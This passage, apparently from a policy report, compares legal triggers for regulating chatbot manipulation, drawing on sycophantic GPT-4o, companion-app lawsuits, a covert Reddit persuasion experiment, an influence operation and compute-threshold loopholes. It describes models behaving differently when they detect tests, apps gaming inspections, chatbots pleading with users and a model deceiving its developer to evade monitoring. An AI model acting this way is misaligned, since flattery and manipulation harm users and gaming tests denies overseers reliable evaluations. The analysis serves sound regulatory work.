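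**Risk tier.** This trigger might have caught the influence operation, which spread political messages. The AI Act's entry on elections would apply only if the operation's clients wanted to affect a vote, and it is unclear whether they did. None of the other products had a purpose on the Act's high-risk list.

A trigger based on conduct would have caught the cases in both sets of lawsuits, because state consumer protection laws bind businesses of any size. But the judge in Garcia's lawsuit treated Character.AI as a product only for her claims about defects such as missing age checks, not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Manipulation usually happens through what a chatbot says. If a court later decides that chatbot output is protected speech, US rules on manipulative replies could become much harder to enforce.

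The AI Act's ban might not cover the GPT-4o update because the ban requires significant harm, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act might not treat a model's tone as part of an "interface". The false identities on Reddit were plainly deceptive, but consumer law binds traders and the university was selling nothing, while the AI Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. The influence operator was a business, but the people it deceived were not its customers, and nobody has shown that it did them significant harm.

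### Whose aim did the manipulation serve?

The plaintiffs in the lawsuits say the deployer gained from keeping people attached to its product. In the Reddit experiment and the influence operation, outsiders used someone else's model for their own ends. The flattering update and GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have benefited nobody. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the updated GPT-4o clearly had different goals from those OpenAI wanted, since the company's own guidelines prohibit sycophancy.

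This difference explains much of the pattern for the dominance and captivity triggers. Both depend on a company's relationship with its users, and an outsider has no such relationship with the people it deceives. The triggers could matter in the lawsuits, where the company allegedly benefited from its users' attachment.

It also helps explain the results for conduct rules. When a deployer manipulates its own customers, an authority knows whom to pursue and can look for a commercial motive. An outsider may be anonymous, abroad or, like a university, outside consumer law. When a model's behaviour serves no one, a rule that requires intent or a conflict of interest does not apply. The most useful duty in that case is to test the model before release, which is how OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

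The results for reach and capability depend on which platform and which model someone happened to use. If the influence operator had run the same personas with a small downloadable model, the capability trigger would have missed the case instead of catching it, even though the aim and the victims would have been the same.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. OpenAI didn't want a sycophantic model, but it wanted users to approve of its model, and the training rewarded approval. The company later said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the flattery had been subtle enough for users to enjoy without complaining, OpenAI would have had less reason to remove it, and behaviour that began by accident could have gone on serving the deployer.

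Motives are also hard to infer from a business model. Character.AI introduced advertising only in mid-2025, after Garcia had sued, so advertising cannot explain the conduct she alleged. Subscriptions or the hope of rapid growth might explain it, but the parties settled, so no court will examine the company's reasons in her case.

### Cases that never surface

These cases became public because users noticed absurd flattery, families lost children, the Zurich researchers reported themselves, and two AI companies disclosed what they had found. A product that quietly recommends the seller who pays the highest commission produces no such event. Its users may be satisfied with what they bought and never learn that a better option existed. None of the cases involves shopping, although commercial steering may well be the most common form of manipulation once assistants carry advertising.

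The Reddit experiment suggests that even people who enjoy picking arguments apart can miss AI-written comments for months. According to the researchers' draft paper, no forum users raised concerns in that time that AI had written the comments.

Large companies are also more likely to be found out. Suppose that one in 100,000 people harmed by a chatbot makes the story public. An assistant that harms a million people would lead to about ten public stories on average, so the problem would almost certainly become known. A small app that harms 2,000 people has only a 2% chance of leading to one. If 500 such apps together harmed a million people, about 490 of them would remain unknown. These figures are invented, but the effect would be similar with others.

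Lawyers and journalists probably make the imbalance worse. A lawsuit against a rich company can pay for years of legal work, while a tiny app may have no money to win. Garcia, for example, sued Google as well as the start-up. Journalists have a reason to write about ChatGPT because their readers have heard of it.

The same bias favors the capability trigger. Anthropic can find influence operations that use Claude, but it cannot see those that run a downloaded model on their own computers. Reports from leading developers will therefore mostly describe misuse of leading models, even if most operators use weaker ones.

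### How much can six rows show?

The table contains only problem cases, so it shows what each trigger misses but not whom it burdens needlessly. A rule that imposed the same duties on every chatbot would catch every case in the table, including Character.AI, but it would also bind thousands of harmless products. A fair comparison of the triggers would also need to include honest products, such as the wellness app Flourish.

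There is little evidence even on misses. Capability and conduct rules give clearly different results in only one row, GPT-6.1 Astra, and capability and reach rules never do. Capability does better than dominance in three rows and worse in none. But if two triggers were equally good, one or the other would still do better in all three rows where they differ 25% of the time (2 × 0.5^3). That calculation also assumes the rows are independent, although OpenAI's models appear in four of the six and GPT-4o in at least three.

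The scores also count each case once, regardless of how much harm it involved. The deaths alleged in the lawsuits matter far more than an unreleased model's false reports. If the lawsuits made up most of the total, conduct rules would rank above a capability trigger, because they catch both sets of lawsuits, while it is unclear whether a capability trigger would have caught Character.AI. A ranking would therefore depend heavily on the weights, which cannot be derived from the cases.

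A single case can still disprove a general claim. Character.AI faced allegations of the gravest harm while falling well below the EU's threshold for reach. In the Reddit experiment, a few researchers with no market power deceived people for months. GPT-6.1 Astra's developer found a dangerous tendency before release, when a ban on manipulating consumers had nothing to apply to.

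## Can the triggers be combined, and how are they evaded?

No single trigger clearly caught all of the known cases, so lawmakers may want to use more than one. They can apply a duty only when two conditions are met, apply it when either is met, or give everyone a basic duty and add more duties for some. Laws mix these methods. The Digital Markets Act, for example, requires a company to meet both a financial test and a user test, but the company can meet the financial test through either turnover or market value.

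In this invented example, 100 of the 1,000 chatbots in a market manipulate people. Meeting the size trigger makes a chatbot neither more nor less likely to meet the capability trigger.

| Rule | Manipulative chatbots covered (of 100) | Harmless chatbots covered (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 40 | 90 |
| Capability only | 50 | 180 |
| Both required | 20 | 18 |
| Either sufficient | 70 | 252 |
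| Basic duty for all, more if either applies | 100 (70 with more) | 900 (252 with more) |

Requiring both facts exempts almost every harmless chatbot, but it also exempts 80 of the manipulative ones. That may be acceptable for an expensive duty such as an annual audit, but not for a ban on lying to customers.

Large companies often have capable models, so the size and capability triggers often cover the same products. If 35 of the 40 manipulative chatbots above the size threshold also met the capability trigger, a rule that accepted either trigger would cover only 55. A second trigger helps most when it covers different products from the first, as captivity might if lawmakers combined it with reach.

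### California's two steps

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes basic duties on developers of very large models and further duties on those that also have high revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

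| Company (invented) | More than 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that rents a model | No | No | No duties |
| Supermarket chain with a small chatbot of its own | No | Yes | No duties |
| Start-up that trained a leading model | Yes | No | Basic duties |
| Established AI company | Yes | Yes | All duties |

The compute threshold excludes almost every deployer. It probably also excludes a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself used, though the wording leaves some doubt. The revenue threshold then exempts start-ups, but only from the heavier duties.

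Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

A California State Assembly committee added the revenue threshold, at first $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised it to $500 million after opposition and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

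SB 53 hardly covers manipulation. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The crimes include theft by false pretence, so a model that swindled people out of $1 billion on its own might count, but a companion app that pleads with its users would not. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can cause a reportable incident, but the law has no equivalent for a model that deceives a user.

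### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than SB 53 and drop the compute threshold. In their sample wording, a law on frontier AI would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's safety depends on how the whole firm operates and can change overnight, whereas a medicine stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

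Lawmakers would have to update this trigger less often, because companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Spending is also easier to define than training compute. To measure compute, regulators must decide whether to count the work lost when a developer restarts a failed run, and whether to count the computation used to generate training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes.

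A company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by asking whether one owner controls several banks. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. This last point would not apply to a law on manipulation, which would have to cover thousands of deployers.

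The main objection is that the trigger doesn't cover anyone behind the frontier. Character.AI spent roughly $10 million a month on computing in 2025, far below the proposed threshold. The trigger also misses small open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that people can download and adapt these models on consumer hardware, where rules aimed at leading developers have little effect, although rules on the finished product may still apply.

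Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. Their proposal concerns risks such as biological weapons and models that escape control, and they do not want it to replace other AI laws. The objection therefore weakens their proposal less than it weakens the case for using the same trigger for consumer manipulation.

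### Designating companies by signs of foreclosure

Another proposal would replace size with evidence that a company is shutting out competitors. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that rents its AI model to other businesses while running its own app on it. Such a company might give its rivals slower or less capable service. Besanson suggests that regulators could impose duties when four conditions hold at once:

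- other businesses depend heavily on the model;
- its owner competes with them in several product categories;
- tests show that the owner gives them worse service or withholds its best models without adequate explanation;
- switching to another supplier is costly.

Regulators could measure dependence using surveys and switching costs from contracts. They could detect worse service by sending identical requests through the owner's app and the interface it sells to others, then comparing speed and errors. In Besanson's illustrative assessment for April 2026, Google and OpenAI met all four conditions, while Anthropic's consumer service met only the one on dependence. Some of the scores rest on judgement, and Besanson presents the results as a rough comparison of risks.

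The proposal covers access for rivals, so a company could serve every rival equally well and still manipulate its own users. But regulators could adapt the paired test by asking a shopping assistant for the same product from two accounts, one of which had mentioned being lonely or in debt, and checking whether the assistant pressed that customer harder to buy. Besanson's trigger requires proof of worse treatment, so it would usually apply only after the harm had begun, and a manipulation trigger built the same way would have the same weakness.

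### Disputes over size

Companies can dispute even a simple user count. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users for the fashion retailer Zalando, which claimed about 30 million. The figures differed because Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part of the site is a platform under the Digital Services Act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could count all visitors.

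The ruling makes it risky for a company to keep poor records, but a company with good records can still report a narrow figure. OpenAI, for instance, reports users of ChatGPT's search function separately. Euronews reported that Zalando had complained that there was no clear and consistent method for deciding which platforms were very large. The Commission has the power to set such a method.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has contested its status as a gatekeeper since 2023. Its main arguments were that most of its market value came from China, as Al Bawaba's *TikTok loses bid to ditch EU digital gatekeeper designation* (2024) reported, and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies, not that it had too few users. The EU's General Court rejected the case in July 2024. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that TikTok had since strengthened its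 position despite new competing services from Meta and Alphabet, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*.

ByteDance appealed. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May 2026, the Commission's lawyer argued that users can be locked in even when some use several services. That argument would matter for chatbots, since many people use more than one.

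In October 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that under the opinion's standard a company must cast doubt on the presumption "with a high degree of plausibility". If it does, the Commission must open a market investigation. The Court has not yet ruled.

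These lawsuits are slow, but they don't necessarily delay protection for users. According to Digital Policy Alert, the General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend ByteDance's designation, so the duties applied while the case continued. For chatbots, the longer delay may come before designation. ChatGPT's extra duties will start more than 14 months after its user figures became public.

In *European Commission dismisses Zalando’s VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the law firm RPC advises platforms nearing the 45 million user threshold to consider adapting before they are designated. To avoid an audit, a company is more likely to split a service into parts that fall below the threshold than to turn away paying customers. Apple argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services, but the General Court treated them as one in July 2026, according to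 Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

Revenue thresholds have a similar problem with ownership. SB 53 adds up the revenue of companies under common control, but a large company can hire a start-up's founders and license its technology without buying the start-up, as Google did with Character.AI. The start-up's revenue would then probably count separately.

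### Why compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Leading developers keep using more computation, so the threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional. Developers also learn to get more capability from less computation, so capable models can stay below the threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, if lawmakers set a compute threshold at the frontier, leading models would use ten times that amount about 20 months later. Running a capable model is also becoming cheaper. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale diminish, so the advantage of the largest models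 shrinks and limits on total compute may not keep advanced abilities from spreading.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to keep a capable model below a compute threshold. Its estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute |
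|---|---|---|
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | A new model learns from an existing one's outputs | Up to about 10 times |
| Expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% |
| More computation per answer | The finished model uses 100 to 1,000 times as much computation when it answers | About 100 times |

Suppose a model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, four times the AI Act's threshold. If distillation saved the full factor of ten, the developer would need only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would escape the presumption. Extra computation per answer is expensive for a product with millions of users, but if the cost of that computation fell 13-fold a year, the savings would offset even a hundredfold increase in under two years. Choosing the best of a dozen replies, which made a small model as persuasive as GPT-4o, also uses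 extra computation per answer but costs much less than a hundredfold increase.

Regulators could close some of these gaps by counting more of the compute used to develop a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including the "teacher" model used in distillation and abandoned branches of training, but excluding openly available resources. A company that distilled a free downloadable model might therefore still avoid counting that model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that US law should count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. That threshold is lower than the one-third test in the Commission's guidelines, but it leaves the same gap for companion apps.

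Even a perfect rule for counting compute would need someone to check the figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

Lawmakers can also update the threshold. The Commission can amend the AI Act's figure by itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. From January 2027, a California state department will recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A relative definition would need fewer updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend partly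 on what competitors released.

Despite these faults, compute is one of the few things a regulator can ask about before a model exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful for screening models early but cannot govern what happens after training. Much of the manipulation risk arises after training, when a deployer decides what to reward.

### Tests that a model or company can game

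A law could instead rely on tests of ability or behaviour, but a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. If such a model manipulated people less during tests, the results would understate the risk to ordinary users.

A deployer could create the same problem on purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A companion app could likewise let new users leave without complaint and plead only with those who had been using it for six months. Inspectors would need older accounts with realistic histories to detect this.

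Developers also judge themselves by their own standards. Google decides what counts as "substantial" persuasion under its framework, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent this.

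Outside testers would help, but as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a developer still has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brings it under the law. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer above a compute or spending threshold to have its models tested, and using the results only to decide which further duties apply.

### Who bears the cost

Many compliance costs are fixed. A €500,000 audit would take 5% of the annual turnover of a company that makes €10 million, but only 0.005% for one that makes €10 billion. If both had to pay, the rule would protect the larger company from competition.

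The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz makes this argument about state AI laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It says start-ups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to avoid the burden, since they cannot easily withdraw from one state or pass the cost on to customers. The firm invests in start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules, but the arithmetic is still correct.

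Thresholds based on revenue or research spending address much of this objection, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list lower pressure towards market concentration as one advantage of their threshold. A threshold can still discourage growth if crossing it immediately brings large new costs. Adding duties gradually would make that increase less sudden.

If a conduct rule exempted small companies, a small app could manipulate its users and so earn more from each of them than a large rival that had to follow the rule. This might help the app compete, but at its users' expense.

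Duties on developers can also affect small companies indirectly, through higher prices or stricter terms for using a model. Where separate laws cover the developer, the deployer and the platform, each law may omit a problem on the assumption that another covers it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that EU law may separately regulate an AI system and the platform it operates on, and so miss harm caused by their interaction.

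### An illustration with three layers

The following design illustrates how the methods of combining triggers could work together. It is not a recommendation, and all its figures are invented.

| Layer | Who is covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone | Any business that offers consumers a chatbot | Let users leave when they say goodbye, tell no lies to influence them, and disclose payments for recommendations |
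| 2. Either fact is sufficient | Deployers with at least 1 million monthly users, or whose users would lose over half their stored history by moving to a rival | Test the chatbot every three months, including on simulated vulnerable users, and send the results to the authority |
| 3. Both facts are required | Developers whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and passed a set score on a persuasion test | Monitor customers' use for manipulation campaigns, and let outside experts repeat the tests |

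Every developer above 10^25 FLOP would have to take the persuasion test, so none could avoid the third layer by declining to look.

Two deployers show how the layers apply. One runs a small companion app built on a downloadable model. The other runs a dominant assistant on a model it trained and also rents to other businesses.

| | Small companion app | Dominant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 200,000 | 50 million |
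| History lost by moving to a rival | 80% | 10% |
| Training compute | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Persuasion test | Not required | Above the set score |
| Layer 1 | Applies | Applies |
| Layer 2 | Applies because of captivity | Applies because of reach |
| Layer 3 | Does not apply | Applies |
| Yearly cost of layers 2 and 3 | €60,000 | €3 million |
| Cost as a share of turnover | 3% of €2 million | 0.06% of €5 billion |

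If the app pleads with a user who says good night, it breaks the first layer's rule, and the second layer's tests should detect this even if no one complains. The same rule applies to the assistant when people say goodbye. Its provider must also watch for outsiders who use the model to manipulate others, such as people running influence campaigns. No layer depends on market share, so the authority never has to prove that the assistant is dominant.

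As a share of turnover, the small company pays 50 times as much as the dominant one. Lawmakers could reduce the difference by having the authority run the tests at public expense for companies with few staff.

Both companies could also escape a layer. The app could escape the second by building a better export tool, so that users who moved lost only 40% of their history. Its users would gain a practical way out, but those who had grown attached might find leaving just as painful, and nobody would be testing the chatbot regularly any more. The assistant's owner could escape the third layer by distilling its model down to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first two layers would still protect the assistant's own users, but the owner would no longer have to look for people misusing the model.

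The second layer also lets deployers test themselves. An app could recognise the deployer's test accounts and respond with a polite goodbye when they sign off, so the authority would still need to keep a few long-standing accounts of its own and occasionally use them to check how the app responds to a goodbye.
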